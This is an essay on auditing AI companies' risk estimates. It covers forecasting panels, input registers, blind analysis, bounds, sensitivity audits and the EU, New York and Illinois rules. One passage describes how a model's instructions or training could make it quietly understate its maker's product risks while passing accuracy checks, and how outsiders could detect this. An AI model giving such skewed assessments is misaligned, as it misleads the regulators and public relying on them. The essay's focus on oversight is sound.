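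The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions a plan to find the most accurate panellists on questions such as coding benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics. This plan applies the logic of seed questions to people who mostly disagree about AI in good faith.

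Its survey of May and June 2026 shows how to keep capability and harm apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progresses slowly and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities and that a panel gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance:

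0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.08% = 0.26%

If the analyst raises that chance to 60 percent because of the panel's poor record on capability, the total rises to 0.63 percent. Capability seeds can justify this correction. But if the panel had shaded the 1 percent down to 0.1 percent, the corrected total would be about 0.09 percent, and no benchmark result would reveal the shading.

Some seed questions about harm do exist. People reported nearly 21 billion dollars of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert in the same survey expected 25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and 31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, the corresponding forecasts were 46 and 70 billion. The 2026 figure will soon be available to score experts on a question close to the ransom scenario. This seed is noisy, because the total includes a lot of ordinary fraud and depends on how many victims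 report, but a series of such questions would eventually reveal an expert who consistently minimises the harm from AI. There are hardly any biological attacks or loss-of-control events to score, so the weights are based on the least evidence for the answers that a developer might most want to influence.

### Panels of language models

Language models can answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon, so building a track record is much easier for them than for human experts. In the experiment by Zheng and Zhang, raising the number of seed questions per subject from five to fifty improved the accuracy of a panel of seven models from 85.85 to 87.42 percent. Selecting by past performance seems to matter a lot in forecasting too. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best AI forecasters trailed a team of professionals by only 0.26 points per question, while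 a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08.

Seeds for language models need particular care, because the answers may be in a model's training data. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. But many of its questions come with a price from a betting market. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it. Most of the numbers in an AI risk model have no market price, so a good score earned with one is weak evidence of how well a language model will estimate them. Risk models also need conditional estimates, such as the number of attacks if the company releases its model. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters were significantly worse at conditional questions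 than at ordinary ones.

A language model has no financial stake in its answers, but the people who instruct or train it may. Whoever writes the instructions can bias its answers to the target questions without changing its answers to the seed questions. Copies of one model given different job titles, like SaferAI's simulated experts, may all be biased in the same direction. The company that trained the model could also, perhaps unintentionally, make it accurate about nearly everything but too reassuring about the company's own products. Seed questions about economics or elections would not reveal that bias.

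Outsiders can investigate this more easily with AI models than with people. They can use identical instructions for seed and target questions, and have models from several developers assess every developer's products. If each model rates its own maker's products as less risky than the other models do, the difference needs an explanation. If they all give the same low number, that is less reassuring than it looks, because developers train on much of the same text and share an interest in the public's confidence in AI.

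## Fixing inputs in advance, reporting ranges and outside audit

Even with a well-chosen panel of experts, someone at the company can reopen the one input that looks too high, or stop checking once the total falls below the threshold. Safeguards against this have to apply to the model and how the company uses it.

### A register of inputs

An input register is a dated list of every choice that goes into a risk model, written before anyone computes the result. For each number, it gives the value, the range, the evidence, the reasoning and the person who supplied it. It also covers the list of scenarios, the shape of the curves, the choice of panel and the rule for combining the experts' estimates, because any of these can change the result. For SaferAI's panel of nine, the register would be a long but manageable spreadsheet of 1,800 numbers per round.

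People can still change an input after they see the result, but they have to log the change beside its effect. The log for the ransom example might look like this:

| Date | What the analysts do | Reason | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Fix all seven inputs | | Not yet computed |
| 8 March | Compute the result | | $125 million |
| 12 March | Cut attackers from 200 to 150 | Police report | $94 million |
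| 15 March | Check attempts per attacker, no change | Court records | $94 million |
| 20 March | Raise harm per attack from $10 million to $12 million | Insurance claims | $112.5 million |
| 2 April | Cut the backup step from 0.5 to 0.4 | Incident reports | $90 million |

Each change may be right, but a reader can see that the first estimate was above the threshold of 100 million dollars, that the last change brought it below, and that nobody checked the other three steps of the attack. This is why the log has to include checks that changed nothing. A stricter rule would require the analysts to review all the inputs whenever they reopen one. In the earlier example of a one-sided complaint, that review would have led to the correct estimate of 109 million dollars instead of 82 million.

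Medicine provides some evidence that committing to choices in advance works. In 2015, Robert M. Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart disease trials funded by one US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit from the treatment. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials found one. Registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since earlier trials may have already found the treatments with large effects.

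Someone also has to check published results against the register. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to warrant a letter of correction. On average, each trial reported about five outcomes that its researchers had not declared in advance.

A company could get around the register by running the model in private, tuning the inputs and then dating the register. To prevent this, it can fix the inputs before it tests the new AI model. SaferAI's method suits this well, because the experts say in advance what attackers could do with a system that completes each benchmark task. The company could deposit the register with a regulator. If the contents are secret, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the register, a short code computed from the file that would no longer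 match if anyone edited the file.

Fixed inputs become outdated in a field where a company may release several models in a year, so analysts should schedule updates, for example every three months, and accept new evidence by the same rule whichever way it points. Suppose that new evidence is equally likely to raise or lower each input by a quarter, independently of the others. If the analysts accept all of it, the expected harm stays at 125 million dollars on average. If they accept only evidence that lowers an input, each input falls by an eighth on average, and the expected harm falls to about 49 million. Urgent news may justify an update between scheduled dates, but the analysts should then review every input.

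### Choosing without seeing the answer

Physicists sometimes go further and hide the result from the people making the choices. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, quotes Richard Feynman on why this might help. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low. Later physicists who got a figure well above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, while those who got a closer one "didn't look so hard". *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the same mistake in modern experiments, where researchers stop looking for bugs once their result agrees with expectations. JPMorgan's reviewers similarly missed an error that gave a welcome result.

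Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes a remedy from the 1930s. Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked a machinist to pick an angle near 340 degrees and did not measure it exactly until the analysis was complete.

Later experiments did this with software. KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, measured a very small number that describes a difference between matter and antimatter. The analysts saw only this:

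hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

The software chose the sign and the constant C at random and hid both from the analysts. The analysts could therefore select data and correct errors without knowing the actual result or whether each change raised or lowered it. They revealed the result a week before announcing it. At BABAR, an experiment in California, colleagues often review an analysis and ask for changes while the result is still hidden.

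*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes a strict rule under which the team has to accept the revealed result without changing any step. That could force the team to publish a known mistake. As a compromise, a company could publish the blind result and any later correction side by side in its risk register.

Physicists disagree about how much they need blinding. Roodman points to a set of particle lifetime measurements that agree suspiciously well, with only a 1.5 percent probability of such close agreement by chance. Golub replies that there is surprisingly little evidence of bias in physics, and that blinding makes it harder to find errors nobody planned for, as when KTeV had to reveal the sign early to study its errors properly. Golub also notes that determined researchers have biased results even in double-blind medical trials. This last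 point matters more for AI companies than for physicists, because the companies have far more money at stake.

In 2015, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other fields to adopt blind analysis (Stanford News, 2015). For the ransom model, an outside custodian could multiply the harm per attack by a secret factor, such as 3.7. The analysts would work with 37 million dollars instead of 10 million and see a total of 462.5 million. If they found an error and lowered the value of one step from 0.5 to 0.45, the total would fall by 10 percent to about 416 million. They would know how much the correction mattered, but not whether the true figure was now below 100 million. Once the analysts and reviewers were satisfied, the custodian would divide the total by 3.7.

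Analysts who know what a typical attack costs could guess the factor. It would be safer for one group to estimate the number of attackers and attempts, another the four steps and a third the harm, with only the custodian seeing all the numbers. The custodian should not work for the company. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* makes the related point that blinding takes at least two parties, one to hide the data and one to design the analysis.

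KTeV's random sign hid the direction of each change, but the AI version cannot, because everyone knows that a lower probability of success means less expected harm. Blinding would prevent analysts from ending their revisions as soon as the total drops below the threshold, but someone could still deliberately lower every input.

### Distance to the threshold

A company that publishes an estimate can also publish how little it would take to reverse the decision. A simple measure is the smallest percentage by which all the inputs would have to move together to bring the result to the threshold. If the model multiplies *n* inputs, the result is *E* and the threshold is *T*:

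distance = |1 − (T / E)^(1/n)|

For the ransom example, this gives the 3.1 percent calculated earlier. The distance grows as the estimate moves away from the threshold of 100 million dollars:

| Expected harm | Joint change that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Every input 28 percent lower |
| $125 million | Every input 3.1 percent lower |
| $80 million | Every input 3.2 percent higher |
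| $20 million | Every input 26 percent higher |

Changes of about 3 percent to each input are well within honest disagreement, so an estimate of 125 million or 80 million doesn't establish which side of the threshold the true figure is on. An estimate of 20 million is much harder to dismiss, because if the true figure were 100 million, someone would have had to understate every input by about a fifth.

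The measure treats well-supported and poorly supported inputs alike. If insurance claims and police records establish the harm, the attackers and the attempts, only the four probabilities can change, and each has to fall by 5.4 percent. A company can also raise the distance from 3.1 to 5.4 percent without any new evidence by merging the four steps into a single probability, because the model would then have four inputs instead of seven. The register should therefore fix the structure of the model as well as its numbers. Even then, the distance does not account for scenarios that the model leaves out.

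### Bounds instead of a single distribution

Monte Carlo simulation needs a probability distribution for every uncertain input. If the analysts know only that a value lies between two limits, any distribution they choose adds information they don't have. They can instead carry the limits through the calculation. Suppose they can defend these bounds for the ransom example:

| Input | Lowest and highest value | Expected harm with bounds on this input and all those above |
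|---|---|---|
| Harm per attack | $8 million to $15 million | $100 million to $188 million |
| Attackers per year | 150 to 300 | $75 million to $281 million |
| Attempts per attacker | 1 to 1.5 | $75 million to $422 million |
| First step | 0.4 to 0.6 | $60 million to $506 million |
| Second step | 0.4 to 0.6 | $48 million to $608 million |
| Third step | 0.4 to 0.6 | $38 million to $729 million |
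| Fourth step | 0.4 to 0.6 | $31 million to $875 million |

No input has a range wider than a factor of two, yet the highest result is about 28 times the lowest.

Monte Carlo ranges are usually narrower than bounds because they rest on further assumptions. In the first version of the ransom example, the probability of each of the four steps could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The bounds were 16 and 480 million dollars, while 90 percent of the simulated results fell between 50 and 240 million. Much of the difference comes from assuming that the four probabilities vary independently, so that a high value for one step is usually combined with middling or low values for others. If nobody can justify that assumption, the narrower range makes the estimate look more certain than the evidence supports.

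A range from 31 to 875 million dollars shows where better evidence would help most, though critics can reasonably object that it does not settle the decision. Uncertainty about the four steps together widens the result about fivefold, compared with twofold for the number of attackers. If better data showed at least 200 attackers making one attempt each, and at least 10 million dollars of harm per success, the whole range would be above the threshold as long as each step worked at least 47.3 percent of the time.

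When the threshold still falls inside the range, someone has to make a policy choice about what happens. A regulator could require the highest value to be below the threshold before a release, or it could act only if the lowest value is above it. The choice affects how people will want to tune the bounds. A company that wants to release its AI model gains from narrow bounds under the first rule and from wide bounds under the second, since a low enough minimum always permits the release.

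### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Bounds on the inputs are less useful for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because experts may not agree on the steps that would lead to it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against such an event.

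His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so your evidence supports a "belief" of 1/6 that you will roll one. Four sides could have a star, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility is your ignorance of the other three sides. You might instead put the probability at 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that single figure doesn't show the gap.

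Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). They add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Three formulas connect the terms:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I
- Probability = C / (C + N)

In one study, a group concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The triplet [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives a probability of 0.25, and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.001. If these triplets were the groups' real views, they would agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ on the evidence against it. This possible agreement could not be shown by a single probability from each group, though nobody has asked the groups whether it exists.

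The method also gives an analyst more room for tuning. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain. The analyst has to decide whether the rest is ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen, and then how to treat conflict between the two experts. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what remains, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn's calculations give very different answers:

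| How the analyst treats the rest | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts only 30 percent reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |

Lohn acknowledges that it is an important shortcoming to have several combination rules that give varied and sometimes strange results. He also accepts that experts may be less accurate with these terms because they have practised more with probabilities. A company that uses the method should ask each expert for the full triplet and record the combination rule in its register before it sees the answers.

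A motivated expert might also claim almost total ignorance by answering [0.001, 0, 0.999]. This answer looks reassuring if the threshold applies to belief, but is a reason to delay if it applies to plausibility. Neither reading is neutral, so the regulator has to choose between them openly.

Lohn thinks ordinary probability is often appropriate for cyberattacks, because they are common enough to provide statistics. The triplets are better suited to loss of control, where Anthropic's misalignment model uses words such as "very low". If a triplet accompanied "very low", an outsider could tell whether Anthropic had strong evidence of safety or merely little evidence of danger.

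### Sensitivity auditing

None of these calculations tests the model's basic design. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and colleagues proposed a wider check in 2013, which they called sensitivity auditing. Besides the inputs, a sensitivity audit examines who built the model, for what purpose, and what they assumed without saying so. Under its rules, auditors also look for uncertainty that someone has exaggerated or played down for convenience. They check whether the model answers the right question too, since a model with correct arithmetic can still answer the wrong one.

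Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres had already made a similar criticism in 2010 of the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. The review's team had defended its conclusions with a sensitivity analysis, but Saltelli and d'Hombres argued that the analysis explored too little of the uncertainty to show that the conclusions were robust.

An auditor of the ransom model might ask why it leaves out deaths in hospitals, why the bounds on each step stop at 0.4 and 0.6, and whether the company would have accepted the same model if it had shown twice the harm. These questions can expose motivated tuning of the scenarios and the policy inputs, which checking each input separately would miss. But the audit produces no score, and two auditors may disagree about which assumptions matter, so it works best as a list of objections that the company has to answer in public.

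### Parallel models

A second team can build its own model from the same evidence without seeing the first team's work. If their estimates differ, the teams compare their registers to find which inputs caused the difference. For example, if one team puts each of the four steps in the ransom example at 0.5 and the other puts each at 0.4, their totals are 125 million and 51 million dollars, and the difference comes entirely from those steps.

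Honest teams can get very different results from the same data. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported that 29 teams had used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to almost three times the odds, and 20 teams found a statistically significant effect. A gap between a developer's model and an outsider's is therefore not evidence of motive on its own, just as the gap between the two American earthquake studies was not. But if a company publishes only its own estimate, readers can't see how much the result depends on which team produced it.

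The company also has to say in advance whether it will act on the higher or the lower estimate. If it decides after seeing the estimates, it can pick the outcome, just as it could by redoing only the estimates it dislikes.

Two risk models that use the same benchmark, experts or language model will share errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence. A second team is most useful when a different organisation funds it and it chooses its own indicators.

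### What the law requires

Three recent texts deal with risk assessment by the largest AI developers. The EU's is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and says xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not listed. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

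The American rules are state laws. The bill that amended New York's RAISE Act sets out the duties that begin in January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

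| | European Union | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of risk | Probability and severity, in numbers or words | Public summary of risk assessments and their results | Public summary of risk assessments and their results |
| Later changes | Date, version, and how and why the report changed | Reasons for material changes to the safety framework | Reasons for material changes to the safety framework |
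| Outside check | Independent evaluators test the AI model, with exceptions | Developer states how far outsiders took part | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |
| Choice of inputs | Some assumptions, and a justification of the risk described | No specific duty | No specific duty |

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to covering the inputs. It requires a developer to give the EU's AI Office a report with its estimates, the results of its risk modelling, and its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the AI model. The report must include a safety margin that accounts for factors such as how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. It must also name foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for safety would no longer hold, which is similar to reporting the distance to the threshold, but in words.

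But the code doesn't ask developers to fix their inputs before they compute the result, or to show how each later change affected it. An estimate can still be a single word such as "moderate". For their most capable AI models, developers usually have to update the report at least every six months. They have to update it sooner if something undermines their case for safety. This protects against ignoring a new danger, but developers remain free to revise the report early when the news is good.

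The outside evaluators in the EU code test what the AI model can do. They don't audit the step from those test results to a probability of harm, which involves most of the judgement. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if the AI model is similar to one already assessed as safe, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

In the two American laws, a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A dozen ransom attacks costing 10 million dollars each would not count, however reliable the estimate. Neither law sets a probability threshold. Both require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

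The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. If the framework promises an input register, the auditor has to check that the company kept one. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for a developer's first failure to follow its framework. Developers could therefore make their choice of inputs auditable by writing the rules for it into their frameworks, but neither state requires them to.

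The two states also leave room for stronger rules. New York's new oversight office may consider further reporting requirements, which might include a list of inputs. Illinois lets developers follow a federal regime instead of its own only if the federal regime requires independent audits of their "assessment of catastrophic risks", which is closer to auditing the estimate itself.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

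An auditor needs access to the inputs, the code and the people who chose the numbers. The Illinois law gives auditors access to all materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted documents, though the company may insist that they read them on its premises without taking copies. Reviewers of Swiss earthquake studies attended the studies' workshops, whereas an annual audit may come long after a release.

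The auditor also has to be free to publish. Anthropic had a veto over METR's review of its February report but did not use it. The EU code better protects independent evaluators of AI models already on the market. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its conditions, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. In Illinois, the company publishes the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and may redact trade secrets and security details. It has to describe and justify what it removes, but outsiders still can't check redacted inputs.

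Payment is the hardest part of outside audit. The Illinois law forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor every year, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator on audits of 473 industrial plants. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat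 some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The Illinois law adopts only a small part of that arrangement. A state could go further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of its oversight office, though not for audits. Another option is to license auditors. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study the idea. A licensed auditor could lose its licence over a bad audit, but under the federal draft developers would still hire the auditors.

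Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI risk than for chimney smoke, because nobody can measure the chance that criminals will use next year's AI model to disable a company's backups. A second auditor could still rerun the risk model from the register, look for changes missing from the log and ask the experts whether the company had recorded their answers correctly.
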